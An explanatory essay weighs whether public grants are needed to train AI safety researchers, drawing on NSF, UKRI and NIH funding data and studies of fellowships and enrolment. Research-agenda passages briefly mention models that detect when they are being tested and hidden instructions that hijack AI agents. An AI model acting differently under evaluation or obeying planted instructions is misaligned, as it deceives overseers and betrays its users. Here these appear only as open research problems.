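# Is government funding for AI safety and transparency research needed to train the next generation of AI researchers?

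## The question and the argument for public funding

AI safety research is technical work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people intend, and on finding and reducing the harm those systems can cause. Companies, foundations and governments all fund it. Much of the government money goes to universities as research grants. A university grant usually pays for the time of students and junior researchers, so it trains them while producing findings. Supporters of public funding think the training alone is a strong reason for new grants. Critics answer that companies and foundations already fund the field and that it does not lack money.

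The same dispute covers two related fields, AI security and transparency research. AI security research protects AI systems from attack, theft and manipulation. Transparency research consists of interpretability, which studies what happens inside an AI model and why it produces a given output, and other methods that let outsiders examine how a system works and behaves.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction, and secure if it withstands technical interference such as a cyberattack or a leak of its source code. So if a thief copies a well-behaved model, its security has failed, while a chatbot that encourages a vulnerable user in a harmful belief is unsafe even if nobody has tampered with it.

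*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) recommends research on several open problems that give a sense of the daily work. One is how to test a model that can detect when someone is testing it. Another is how to remove dangerous knowledge from a freely downloadable model so thoroughly that nobody can easily train it back in. A third is how to stop attackers from using hidden instructions to hijack AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight.

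More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to that agenda, and their employers give a fair picture of where the research happens. Some work at frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose systems. Others work at universities, including Oxford, Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore. Most of the rest work at nonprofits, such as the Center for AI Safety, or at government bodies, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and its counterparts in Japan and South Korea. Frontier companies have the best models and the most computing power, while universities award the doctorates. People move between all of these places, so researchers often end up working somewhere other than the institution that trained them.

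### How the money reaches a trainee

A grant is money a funder awards for research without expecting repayment, normally to a university on behalf of a professor. A research assistantship is a paid post for a graduate student on a professor's grant, and it usually covers the student's stipend and tuition. A fellowship goes to a named student or researcher rather than to a professor's project. A training grant pays a university to educate a group of students in a chosen field.

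Real programmes mix these forms. In June 2025 CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, announced ten AI safety projects under a programme funded by the Canadian government. Each project receives $100,000 for one year and supports up to two postdoctoral researchers, who have finished a doctorate and hold temporary research posts (Brooks, 2025, *Ten new projects receive funding through the CAISI Research Program at CIFAR*). These are formally project grants, but two salaries would use up most of $100,000, so the government is mainly paying for a year's work by at most twenty young researchers.

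The United States has programmes with the same double purpose. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a large federal funder of university research, lists training "the next generation of researchers and practitioners" among the purposes of its National AI Research Institutes, which link universities with government, industry and nonprofits. This stated aim doesn't show how many of the people who pass through the institutes would have become AI researchers anyway, and much of the disagreement about public funding is over that number.

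### What "needed" can mean

The claim that the field needs public money to train its next generation could mean at least three things. It could mean that without public money there would be no new researchers, that there would be fewer of them, or that there would be fewer of a particular kind, such as researchers who are independent of AI companies or who work on problems that no company has a reason to solve.

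The strict reading, that no new researcher can be trained without government funding, is false. The University of Virginia School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* announced in October 2026 that a company, Mace AI, was funding a doctoral student to work on AI safety and interpretability. Private money can therefore train a new researcher, or at least start to, since Mace AI (2026) has committed to the 2026–27 academic year, with an option to renew, and a doctorate takes several years.

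The composition reading can be correct despite all this, even if the numbers reading is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that private funders would pay for 100 new doctoral students a year, 95 of them sponsored by AI companies. The government creates 30 fellowships for research that companies neglect, and the companies respond by cancelling 30 of their own sponsorships. The field still gets 100 students, but 35 of them now work without a company sponsor, up from 5. The programme has made more students independent of AI companies, even though it was a waste as a way to increase their number.

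The figures rest on the assumption that a student's funder determines how independent the student is, which is not obviously true. The Virginia student works in a university lab under a professor, and Greg Frank, the chief scientist of Mace AI, values university research because outsiders can inspect and verify its methods. A student on a government fellowship may hope for a job at a frontier company and choose topics with that in mind.

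Cory Booker, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, appealed to something like the composition reading in 2026, when a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent in law. The resource gives researchers and students shared access to computing power, data and AI models. In FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*, Booker says the bill would keep a few large companies from being the only ones to shape AI research. Unlike a fellowship, which covers living expenses, the bill would mainly supply tools. Booker's point still applies to training, because a student with a public stipend but no access to a capable model may have to go to a company for one.

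### The argument in five premises

Supporters rarely set out their reasoning in full. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. The field needs more researchers, or different ones, than it would otherwise get.
2. Research grants train researchers.
3. Private funders will not pay for enough of this training, or for the right kind.
4. New public grants would add such researchers, and would not merely raise pay or replace private money.
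5. The researchers would be ready in time and would work where the field needs them.

There is a good case for public grants as a way of training people if all five hold, but not if any one of them fails. Even then, a government might still want to fund the research for its findings.

In the Singapore agenda, Bengio and colleagues find that investment in making AI more capable still outpaces investment in making it safe, and they call for more public and private money for research. They also observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Where developers aren't using those methods, a new doctoral programme would help only indirectly. It would help more with problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, such as how to test a model that can detect when it is being tested.

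The least controversial premise is that research grants train researchers, but how much training a grant pays for depends on how the professor spends it. The money can also go to computing time or to staff who finished their training long ago.

Standard economics gives some support to the claim that private funders will spend too little. A published finding is a public good because many people can use it at once and its producer cannot easily keep anyone from using it. A company that pays for the finding therefore shares the benefit with its competitors. Doctoral education raises a similar problem because much of it is general training, which is as useful to other employers as to the one that pays. A company that sponsors a doctorate in interpretability may lose the graduate to a competitor.

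None of this shows that public grants would fill the gap. Private underfunding describes what happens without new grants, while the fourth premise concerns what people do once the grants are available. Economists use the word additionality for the extent to which funding produces something that would not have happened without it. Additionality is lower when public money replaces private money that would have been spent anyway, which is called crowding out, or when there are too few teachers. If only fifty professors can supervise interpretability research and their groups are full, a new round of grants will at first raise the pay of students who were coming anyway.

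The last premise concerns both when researchers finish their training and where they then work. A government can influence where they work by attaching a service obligation, which requires a student to work for a set period in a given kind of job after graduating, but it has fewer ways to speed up a doctorate.

### The Federation of American Scientists' case

Jam Kraprayoon makes a full version of the argument in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo published in June 2025 by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organisation. Kraprayoon (2025) names three areas in which research is falling behind the technology: understanding the unexpected abilities that AI models develop as they grow, protecting AI hardware and infrastructure from theft and sabotage, and preparing for a world in which many AI agents interact. Kraprayoon argues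 that the market is likely to underinvest in research that is experimental or has no immediate commercial use.

Kraprayoon accepts that companies will solve some of these problems on their own. A company has good reason to fix a chatbot that gives bad customer service or a self-driving car that crashes, since customers complain and courts award damages. These incentives are weaker in the memo's three areas, for a different reason in each. Studying unexpected abilities takes expensive fundamental research that earns little in the short term. Defending data centres against hostile states takes years of development, and companies may fail to coordinate on it without clear demand from buyers. When many agents belonging to many firms cause a failure together, it may be unclear who is liable, so no single firm has much reason to prevent it.

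This account of incentives is plausible, but Kraprayoon does not estimate how large the shortfall is. The account also explains only why research is missing. Showing that researchers are missing too would take a further argument, because a government could commission the neglected work from experienced people without training anyone.

Kraprayoon proposes an AI Frontier Science Fellowship, which NSF would run on two tracks. The first, for "Frontier Scholars", would give doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers financial support, computing resources and periods of work in government laboratories and agencies. The second would recruit researchers for fixed terms to manage small, fast grants in AI assurance and security. Those who did well could become full programme officers or managers at agencies such as NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The fellowship would therefore train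 both researchers and the officials who decide which research the government funds. The government needs more of these officials only if it plans to spend more in this field.

The programme would cost around $40 million a year, including the small grants. That is just over one per cent of the roughly $3.3 billion the federal government invested in non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*. Kraprayoon suggests that NSF could also begin with a pilot of $5 million to $10 million under its existing powers. That option may matter more now that overall federal research funding is due to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Kraprayoon does not estimate how many scholars either sum would support, or how many of them would otherwise have left the field. In support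 of small, fast grants, Kraprayoon cites an earlier NSF programme in which more than a tenth of projects led to transformative results, which is encouraging about research findings but does not show whether such grants help train researchers.

Kraprayoon does not propose a service obligation for the Frontier Scholars, although one of the proposal's models, the CyberCorps Scholarship for Service, requires students to work for the government for a period after they graduate. The proposal does not aim to make researchers independent of companies. Kraprayoon also wants a research consortium in which companies would supply models and computing credits and would get, among other things, help from government-funded researchers with their own deployment problems. The scholars would differ from other AI researchers in the subjects they study. Using public money to train critics and auditors of the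 industry would require a different programme.

A companion memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, applies similar reasoning to interpretability, which its author treats as a subfield of AI safety. The author asks the government to fund foundational research, sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability organisations, and prefer interpretable systems when it buys AI. The author again worries that industry will skip work without quick returns, but acknowledges that AI companies have reached several of the field's recent milestones. None of the three recommendations is a training programme. Grants to universities would also train people, but the tax credits the author suggests for companies might not.

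### The case against

Opponents argue that AI safety research already has private funding. AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products reliable, and those reasons grow with every embarrassing failure. The companies also support outside researchers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), for example, offers safety researchers up to $50,000 in credits for the AI developer's model-training service. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the National Academy of Sciences* (2025), the White House's chief science adviser said that industry spends more than three times as much on research and development as the federal government, and added that "more money has not meant more scientific discovery". Opponents also say that AI safety lacks experienced people to supervise newcomers, and that public funding can't produce them by next year. Public funding may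 even do harm. In a brief against the science budget increases that President Biden proposed in 2021, the libertarian Cato Institute denies that there is any market failure in science to correct. It argues that leading scientists prefer government funding because it lets them study what they like, so it draws them out of industry, and companies that can no longer hire the best people get less from research and cut their own spending. If so, a new public programme would move talented researchers out of industry without increasing their number.

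Neither Kratsios nor the Cato Institute rejects all public funding for research. Kratsios wants agencies to concentrate it on basic research and the national interest, and Kraprayoon quotes the same speech in support of the consortium. The Cato Institute accepts research for a defined government mission and gives cybersecurity as an example, which would seem to include a good deal of AI security research.

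Supporters also argue that private money can't replace public money. *Public and Private R&D Are Complements*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes a division of labour in which firms mostly pay for applied work and the federal government is the main funder of basic research, which then attracts private investment. Kratsios, however, says that industry spends more on its own basic research than the government spends on basic research at universities. Both can be right, because federal agencies also fund basic research outside universities. But training depends on research that employs students, and a company can do a great deal of basic research without employing any.

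The Cato Institute's evidence for crowding out comes largely from studies of productivity and economic growth across whole economies, which do not measure how many people are trained. Its most vivid example does concern people: in 1969 Congress moved to strip pure science from ARPA (now DARPA), and many of the agency's researchers went to a new Xerox laboratory in Palo Alto, where they helped develop the modern personal computer. Cato presents this as proof that government money had been keeping talent away from industry. But government money had also paid those researchers for years before Xerox hired them, so a supporter of public grants could cite the same example as evidence that public funding supplies industry with talent.

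## How a research grant trains a researcher

Funders usually pay for findings, so it is harder to determine how many researchers a grant trains, and in what, than whether it trains any. The NSF programme Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which funded AI safety research at American universities, is a convenient example.

### From the call to the award

NSF published its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), in February 2023. It wanted research on AI systems that stay safe in conditions their designers did not foresee. The methods it envisioned included "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models", which is commonly called interpretability. It excluded research on defending AI systems against adversaries, and therefore most AI security research. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two rounds, with deadlines in May 2023 and January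 2024. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over up to three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over up to four.

Applicants had 15 pages to define safety for their system, state the conditions under which it would hold and explain how they would test it. They could mention students under "broader impacts", the part of an NSF proposal about benefits beyond the research itself, but none of the sections specific to this programme concerned students. NSF also asked for a list of the people involved, which covered unpaid consultants and postdocs but not graduate students. NSF uses the list when choosing reviewers, and at that stage a professor often doesn't know who the students will be.

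NSF hoped to create a community of researchers who work on safe systems, but it defined success as developers of future systems being able to explain why those systems are safe and back the explanation with rigorous evidence. That test does not measure how many researchers a programme trains or how good they are.

NSF then announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison aimed to detect when a system meets data unlike the data it learned from. The University of Virginia planned to generate rare but realistic situations that expose faults in self-driving software, and Virginia Tech and Berkeley planned to work on AI in electric power systems. Only two of the 11, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and the University of Illinois, were clearly about generative AI. The programme therefore shaped what its students became expert in as well as how many there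 were, and it would have trained few people to examine large language models.

Open Philanthropy, a private funder, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a quarter of the programme's planned total. The programme is therefore mixed evidence on whether government funding is needed. A critic can say that a foundation was already willing to pay for this research, and a supporter can reply that the foundation chose to pay through a government agency, which already had the reviewers and the links to universities. NSF now lists the programme as archived, so a professor with a new idea of this kind has to look elsewhere for funding.

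### From the award to a doctorate

A computer science grant typically covers a few weeks of the professor's salary, students' stipends and tuition, perhaps a postdoc, computing, and travel. The university adds a charge, called overhead, for buildings and administration.

Next the professor finds students. Some arrive with an offer to work on the project. Others are already in the department, teaching undergraduates to earn their stipend, and move onto the grant when the professor has room. A new student usually starts with a small, fairly safe piece of the project, such as reproducing an earlier result, and presents the findings at a regular meeting where the professor and older students criticize them. After a year or two the student may be first author of a paper, which anonymous reviewers also criticize. Several papers on related questions make a thesis. By then the student should be choosing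 the questions, which is the ability a doctorate is supposed to certify.

A research grant also pays for training because students learn by doing the research. A student who spends a month working out why a safety test gives false alarms moves the project forward and also learns how to diagnose a bad test, so the month's stipend can't be divided between research and training. Much of what the student learns, such as when to abandon an experiment, is hard to write down or teach in lectures, and people tend to pick it up by working beside someone who has done it before.

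Because the professor has promised the funder results, the project's needs can conflict with the student's training. A student may have to spend a month cleaning data even if the work teaches them nothing new. If the project needs reliable software, a professional engineer may be a better hire than any student.

### What university payrolls show

University payroll records show how far professors spend their grants on trainees. A group of large American universities pooled these records with purchasing data in a project called UMETRICS, which tracks who charged working time to which grant. *Science Funding and Short-Term Economic Activity* (Weinberg, Owen-Smith and colleagues, 2014) used the data to examine federally funded research at nine universities in 2012. Professors made up fewer than one in five of the people employed on this research. About a third were graduate or undergraduate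 students, another third were research staff, and about a tenth were postdocs.

NSF grants supported a higher proportion of students than most federal grants did. NSF supported about 21 per cent of all the people working on federal projects but more than 35 per cent of the graduate students. All these figures count people, not dollars, so a student with a part-time post counts as much as a full-time scientist. They show that trainees are a large part of the grant workforce but don't measure what share of the money reaches them.

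The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), NSF's statistical office, later linked the payroll data to a survey of new PhDs. IRIS (2023), the University of Michigan institute that houses UMETRICS, reports that about half of science and engineering PhDs from research-intensive universities receive research funding at some point in their studies. NCSES's *Research funding of U.S. doctorate students who graduated from 21 UMETRICS institutions* gives more detail on those who graduated between 2014 and 2017. In mathematics and computer science, graduates with research funding had received it for an average of 27.1 months, from 3.4 different grants, and the median team had four people. The average is probably too low for computer science alone, because mathematics students are mostly funded by teaching and the records for some students go back only three years.

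Even so, 27 months is much shorter than a doctorate. The median student in computer and information sciences takes 5.7 years to finish a doctoral programme, according to NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. A typical new PhD has therefore been paid from several grants, with some teaching or fellowship money in between. So a programme that counts everyone it ever paid as a researcher it trained will include people whom other programmes can also count.

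Most of those grants came from the government. NCSES's *Research funding characteristics of U.S. doctorate students* reports that 78.1 per cent of grant-funded mathematics and computer science PhDs had been on an NSF grant, and only 7.2 per cent had worked solely on projects without federal money. These people graduated before the recent surge in private spending on AI, so the balance may have shifted since.

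The records also show where people took their first jobs. In *Wrapping it up in a person*, Zolas, Goldschlag and colleagues (2015) matched the payrolls of eight universities with Census Bureau data on employers. Their sample was 3,197 people who had worked on research grants, received doctorates between 2009 and 2011 and then found work elsewhere in the United States. A year after leaving, 57.1 per cent were in academia, many of them presumably as postdocs, 38.7 per cent were in industry and 4.1 per cent were in government. The results were nearly the same for people on federal grants.

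Those who went into industry tended to join large, high-paying employers. In mathematics and computer science, they earned almost $90,000 on average in the first year. For nearly four students in ten, then, a university grant subsidizes a company's future workforce. Supporters count this as a benefit, but the Cato Institute presumably would not. Zolas and colleagues stress that their findings are descriptive. They cannot tell what the same people would have done without the grants, they cannot track anyone who leaves the country, and the universities they studied are large public ones, mostly in the Midwest. The cohorts are also old enough that hardly any of these people could have joined a frontier AI company.

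### Who picks the topic and who bears the risk

Assistantships are one of several ways to pay for a doctorate, and each gives the student a different amount of freedom. On a research assistantship, the student's topic has to fit the research the professor has already promised the funder. If the grant ends early, the professor can look for another grant or the department can offer the student teaching work. If neither works out, the student may have to change supervisor or leave.

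A fellowship funds the student directly, so the student can choose a topic, and sometimes a supervisor, without being limited to what the professor's grants cover. The student also keeps the fellowship if the professor loses a grant. But a fellowship often runs out before the doctorate is finished, and a student who has used it to study an unusual topic may then struggle to find a grant that covers the same work.

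With a training grant, the funder chooses the field, the university chooses the students, and the students choose projects within the field. The university typically keeps enough money to support enrolled students until they finish, so if the funder doesn't renew the grant, the next cohort loses that funding.

| Main support | Who usually picks the topic | Who bears the risk if money stops | Share of US doctoral students in computing, 2024 |
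|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistantship | The professor, within the grant | The student and the professor | 44.1% |
| Teaching assistantship | The student and the supervisor | The department, then the student | 25.7% |
| Fellowship | The student | The student, once the award runs out | 12.5% |
| Training grant | The student, within a set field | The university and future applicants | 1.5% |
| Own money | The student | The student | 10.1% |
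| Other | Varies | Varies | 6.1% |

The shares are from NCSES's *Primary mechanism of support for full-time graduate students* and cover 20,604 full-time doctoral students in computer and information sciences. Training grants barely exist in computing, but they support 9.8 per cent of doctoral students in biology and biomedicine, so the United States can run them on a large scale. Among master's students in computing, 76.8 per cent pay their own way and only 3 per cent hold research assistantships, so research money reaches very few students in the field below the doctoral level.

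A government that wants more work on problems companies neglect has some reason to prefer assistantships or training grants, because both let it choose the problem. Fellowships are better for training independent researchers, though some fellows will choose subjects the government did not have in mind. Kraprayoon's Frontier Scholars would be a compromise, supporting named people but only for work in the memo's areas.

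Universities pay for some research assistantships from their own budgets. In NCSES's *Primary source of support for full-time graduate students*, the federal government is the main supporter of 22.5 per cent of computing doctoral students, and universities are the main supporters of 61.2 per cent. Companies, foundations, state governments and foreign sources together account for about 6 per cent. Even if every student supported mainly from outside the university held a research assistantship, they would fill about 5,900 of the 9,091 assistantships, and universities would still be paying for the other 3,200, or just over a third. A new federal grant may therefore train nobody new, because a university can move students onto it from its own budget and spend the savings on something else.

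NCSES's *Detailed primary source of federal support for full-time graduate students* lists NSF as the main supporter of 2,653 of these students, or about one in eight computing doctoral students, and the Defense Department as the main supporter of another 794. The NSF share is not directly comparable with the 78.1 per cent in the payroll data, which cover only people who worked on grants and count an NSF grant held at any time. The survey also covers students who did not work on grants, and it records only their main source of support in a single autumn.

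Surveys of the graduates themselves give different results again. NSF explains that university departments report on current students, while new PhDs report on their whole time in graduate school. Among those who finished in 2024, 57.7 per cent named a research assistantship, traineeship or similar post as their main support, according to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support*. The figure was 63.8 per cent for students on temporary visas and 48.8 per cent for citizens and permanent residents, who were more likely to have fellowships. Most new computing PhDs are temporary visa holders, who could not hold a fellowship open only to citizens and permanent residents. A professor with a grant, however, can often hire the best candidate regardless of citizenship.

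### What a doctorate costs

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many doctorates the $10.9 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems could support. It needs two assumptions. One is that a student costs $100,000 a year, a round number meant to cover stipend, tuition and overhead. The other is that half of each grant goes on graduate students and the rest on professors, postdocs, staff and equipment. Then:

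- $10.9 million × ½ ÷ $100,000 = 54.5 student-years
- 54.5 student-years ÷ 5.7 years per doctorate = about 9.6 doctorates

That is slightly less than one doctorate per project. The total rises to about 13 doctorates if a student costs $75,000 a year and falls to about 8 at $125,000. At $100,000 a year, the money would fund 19 doctorates if all of it went to students, which no real project could manage.

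The longest of these awards lasted four years, so none could have supported a student for the full 5.7 years. It is more realistic to assume 27.1 months of support per student, the figure NCSES found in the payroll data. On that basis, the same money would support about 24 students for part of their training, and other grants, teaching or fellowships would have to pay for the rest. An agency could therefore describe the same spending as "ten doctorates" or "24 students supported", and the second would make it look more generous.

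American universities awarded 2,595 doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024. Ten more, spread over several years, would barely change that total, though they could matter in a small speciality. By the same arithmetic, Kraprayoon's proposed pilot of $5 million to $10 million would pay for 50 to 100 student-years, or roughly 9 to 18 complete doctorates, if all of it went to students.

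The estimate counts the whole cost of each student as training. The students would also have produced research, which NSF was paying for in the first place, so the cost of the training alone is lower, by an amount nobody can measure.

Shorter training is much cheaper. *UB trains future AI, cybersecurity and advanced manufacturing workforce* (Hairston, 2026) describes two NSF awards led by the University at Buffalo. One provides $450,000, or $15,000 a student, for 30 undergraduates to do research in cybersecurity and AI, ten each summer for three years. The other provides $500,000, or about $9,300 a student, to train 54 graduate and undergraduate students in building secure AI agents for manufacturing.

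The manufacturing award costs less per student because it offers less. Its students take an eight-module curriculum and practise on a test system, while the summer students carry out research projects. Some of the summer projects, such as finger-vein imaging and identity checks based on brainwaves, use AI to secure other things and are only loosely related to protecting AI itself. The cheaper award is also more relevant to training AI security researchers.

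On the assumptions above, one doctorate costs $570,000, as much as 38 of Buffalo's summer places. This comparison makes the summer programme look like better value than it is, because nobody leaves it able to run a research project. The programme helps the field mainly by persuading good undergraduates to start doctorates they would not otherwise have considered. If it persuades two of the 30, it costs $225,000 to recruit each of them, not including the cost of their doctorates.

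### Britain's doctoral centres in safe AI

Britain uses training grants much more. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, pays universities to run Centres for Doctoral Training, which each admit a group of students every year in a chosen subject. Two of these centres specialise in safe AI.

King's College London announced the older one in *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019), and runs it with Imperial College London. The programme lasts four years, and industry partners have committed more than £1 million, according to the centre's *Training the next generation of experts in methods of safe and trusted AI*. It offers much more training than an assistantship usually does. Besides doing their own research, students take courses in technical methods, ethics and public engagement, do a group project with companies, and can take internships, according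 to the centre's *PhD programme*. They also have peers working on safety, which may matter a good deal in a small field where a student could easily be the only one in their department.

Meroño Peñuela advertised 12 fully funded places at the centre for September 2022, and the centre has since admitted a fifth cohort. If all five cohorts were the same size, it has admitted about 60 students. Those who began in 2022 reached the end of their four years this autumn. Matt MacDermott, a student at the centre, co-wrote a paper that won the best paper award in 2023 at TARK, a conference on reasoning and rationality.

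A centre's subject can become outdated. King's and Imperial built theirs around symbolic AI, in which a system reasons with explicit rules and statements that people can read and sometimes prove correct. The most capable AI systems today are neural networks, which contain no such rules. Symbolic methods may still help, for instance by checking a neural network's proposed actions before it takes them, but a funder choosing a field for safety training in 2026 would be unlikely to start with them. A centre can't change direction as easily as a professor, who can do so at the next application after a three-year grant, because it has staff, courses and several years of students committed to its subject.

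UKRI held a new competition in 2023. Its *Summary of Successful Outline Proposals* (2023), which lists the bids that passed the first stage, includes a King's College London proposal called Safe, Trusted and Responsible Artificial Intelligence (STaR-AI). King's now runs a doctoral programme of that name as its King's Prize Doctoral Programme and has broadened it to include law and the digital humanities. The older centre has also advertised at least four places for "aligned" students, who join its activities but get their funding elsewhere (*Apply Now*, on the centre's website). Evidently, some of the training can continue even if the centre's own grant doesn't fund a full intake of students.

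SAINTS, the new centre at the University of York, will recruit 12 researchers a year for five years in computer science, philosophy, sociology, law and economics, according to *Sociology to play lead role in multidisciplinary centre for doctoral training in AI safety*. York reported when it won the award that SAINTS is one of 12 centres sharing £117 million. An equal split would give each centre £9.75 million, or £162,500 for each of York's 60 students, which is about £40,600 a year. That is well below the American assumption of $100,000, and the degree is also shorter.

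About half of the sum is the student's living allowance. York's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), an advertisement for law graduates, offered £20,780 a year, or about £83,000 over four years. The other half has to cover fees, research costs and the running of the centre. York admitted its first students in the 2024–25 academic year, so its first doctorates are due in 2028 and its fifth cohort's in 2032.

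## What happens to students and careers when grant funding rises or falls

By 2032 York will know how many of its 60 students finished their doctorates and what jobs they took, but not how many of them would have become AI safety researchers without the centre. Comparing them with the applicants York turned down would not answer that, because universities and funders try to pick the most promising people, who tend to do better than the rest with or without the money.

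Comparing funded applicants with rejected ones can overstate the effect of grants, because the funded applicants may have been more likely to become researchers anyway. In a hypothetical example, a funder supports 100 applicants and rejects another 100, and ten years later 60 of the supported applicants and 40 of the rejected ones are researchers. The difference is 20, but if 55 of the supported applicants would have become researchers without a grant, the grants added only five.

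One way to get a more accurate estimate is to compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. Funders usually score applications and pay for the best ones until the money runs out. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are probably about equally good, so if their careers later diverge, the award is a likely cause. This method works badly when programme staff often overrule the scores, because whatever made them rescue an application may also predict success. It is also little help in judging how awards affect the very best applicants, who score far above the cut-off and may have several other offers.

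If Congress suddenly changes one field's budget but not another's, economists can measure how careers changed in each field and subtract one change from the other, a method called difference-in-differences. The method assumes that careers in both fields would have changed in the same way without the budget change. Nobody can check that directly, but it is easier to believe if careers in the two fields were following similar trends beforehand.

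Most research using these methods is about biomedicine, where the main federal funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), supports very large numbers of trainees.

### Fellowships and stipends

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, examined every application for an NIH postdoctoral training grant from 1980 to 2000. Using both an ordinary statistical comparison and the cut-off method, they found that a fellowship led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 20 per cent.

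The same economists found a much poorer return on grants to established scientists. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), they estimated that a standard NIH research grant (an R01, worth roughly $1.7 million) also led to only one additional publication. The effect may be so small because a scientist who misses one grant can often find another. The estimate doesn't measure how well R01s train people, because Jacob and Lefgren counted only the applicants' publications. Much of an R01 pays the salaries of students and postdocs, whose later careers the study didn't track.

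Publications are an indirect measure of training. In *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018) looked instead at whether people stayed in research. They studied scientists who applied for the F32, an NIH postdoctoral fellowship, between 1996 and 2008. *Postdoctoral Fellowships and Career Choice in Science* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the number of applicants at 14,276. The researchers compared winners with very similar unsuccessful applicants and followed both groups' NIH grants until 2015. A fellowship raised the chance of winning any later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and of winning an R01, which usually means that a scientist runs an independent laboratory, by 4.6 to 6.1 points.

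For every 100 F32 fellowships, about five more people won an R01 than would have without them. Fellowships are cheap compared with other research funding. In 2008 the wider NIH programme that includes the F32 spent $751 million on 16,370 people, or about $46,000 each. If an F32 cost the same as the average, each additional R01 winner cost between $750,000 and $1 million for each year the fellowships lasted.

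NIH can fund only a limited number of R01s a year, so when a former fellow wins one, another applicant may well go without. NBER concludes that the fellowships increased the number of scientists doing NIH-funded research, but the evidence fits equally well with the more modest conclusion that they influenced which scientists did it. A government that cares about who works in a field might still want such a programme. The study also misses some successes, because a fellow who became an excellent industrial scientist or ran a laboratory on NSF money would not appear in the NIH grant records.

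*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*, a Russian study, reports less encouraging results from a comparison of winners and rejected applicants in a national competition in medicine. The winners' articles and citations grew no faster than those of the rejected applicants, and winners were no more likely to complete the higher doctorate that Russian scientists can take after their first research degree. When the author pooled these data with similar studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark, a small positive effect appeared, which the author attributes to the maturing of young scientists who already published a lot rather than to the grants.

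Training can also last too long. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* reviews one study in which longer postdocs were not associated with better academic placements, and another in which biomedical scientists who took a postdoc earned less over their lifetimes than those who skipped it. Neither result shows that postdocs harm careers, because people who struggle to find a permanent job tend to remain postdocs.

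Funding for doctoral students affects people earlier, while they are still choosing a career. In *Supporting "The Best and Brightest" in Science and Engineering*, Freeman, Chang and Chiang (2005) used data on more than 200,000 applicants for NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship between 1952 and 2004. They estimated that a 10 per cent increase in the stipend brought 8 to 10 per cent more applications. The measured skill of the winners rose when NSF paid higher stipends and fell when it made more awards.

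With a fixed budget, NSF has to choose between more awards and larger ones. If it had $10 million a year, for example, it could fund 200 students at $50,000 each, or about 182 at $55,000, chosen from a larger pool of applicants. Freeman and colleagues thought there were enough qualified applicants for a sizeable increase in awards without much loss of skill, and that higher stipends could attract some potentially outstanding students who would otherwise choose other careers.

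An application is only weak evidence that someone has changed plans, though, because a bigger award also gives students who were already going to graduate school more reason to apply. Enrolment data are needed to find out whether public money increases the number of students.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

The NIH budget grew from about $13.7 billion in 1998 to almost $28.1 billion in 2004. Blume-Kohout and Clack (2013), in *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, examined how this growth affected the number of people who started and finished biomedical doctorates. They found that each additional NIH-supported student was associated with about one additional new student in the same year.

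The estimate comes from percentages. A 1 per cent rise in the number of students with NIH support went with a 0.85 per cent rise in new full-time enrolment. On average, NIH supported 17,569 students and 20,416 new ones enrolled each year. So:

- 1 per cent of 17,569 = 176 more supported students
- 0.85 per cent of 20,416 = 174 more new students

Blume-Kohout and Clack infer that the new grants displaced little other funding, because enrolment would hardly have changed if universities had just moved existing students onto the grants and spent the savings elsewhere. This is the most direct evidence available that public money adds students.

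The estimated effect on enrolment seems too large, however. A doctorate takes five years or more, so 176 permanent places need only about 35 new students a year to stay full. If the places brought in 174 new students every year, most of those students would soon need other support. Other things that grew along with the NIH budget, such as the number of laboratories, probably account for part of the increase. The enrolment estimate also rests on only eight yearly observations, and the estimates for completed doctorates on only five.

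In those later estimates, a 1 per cent rise in the share of students with NIH support was associated with a fall of nearly 2 per cent in completed PhDs six years later, relative to the number who had enrolled. Blume-Kohout and Clack suggest several reasons. Universities may have filled the extra places with weaker applicants, who were more likely to drop out. Some students may have taken a master's degree and left for a job. Others may have stayed on past six years because there was now money to pay them, in which case their PhDs were only delayed.

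The timing of support also seems to matter. When more money became available as students entered their third and fourth years, more of them finished two or three years later. With so few observations, this could easily be chance, but it is plausible because by the third year a department has a good idea of who is likely to finish, and those students may need only enough money to keep going.

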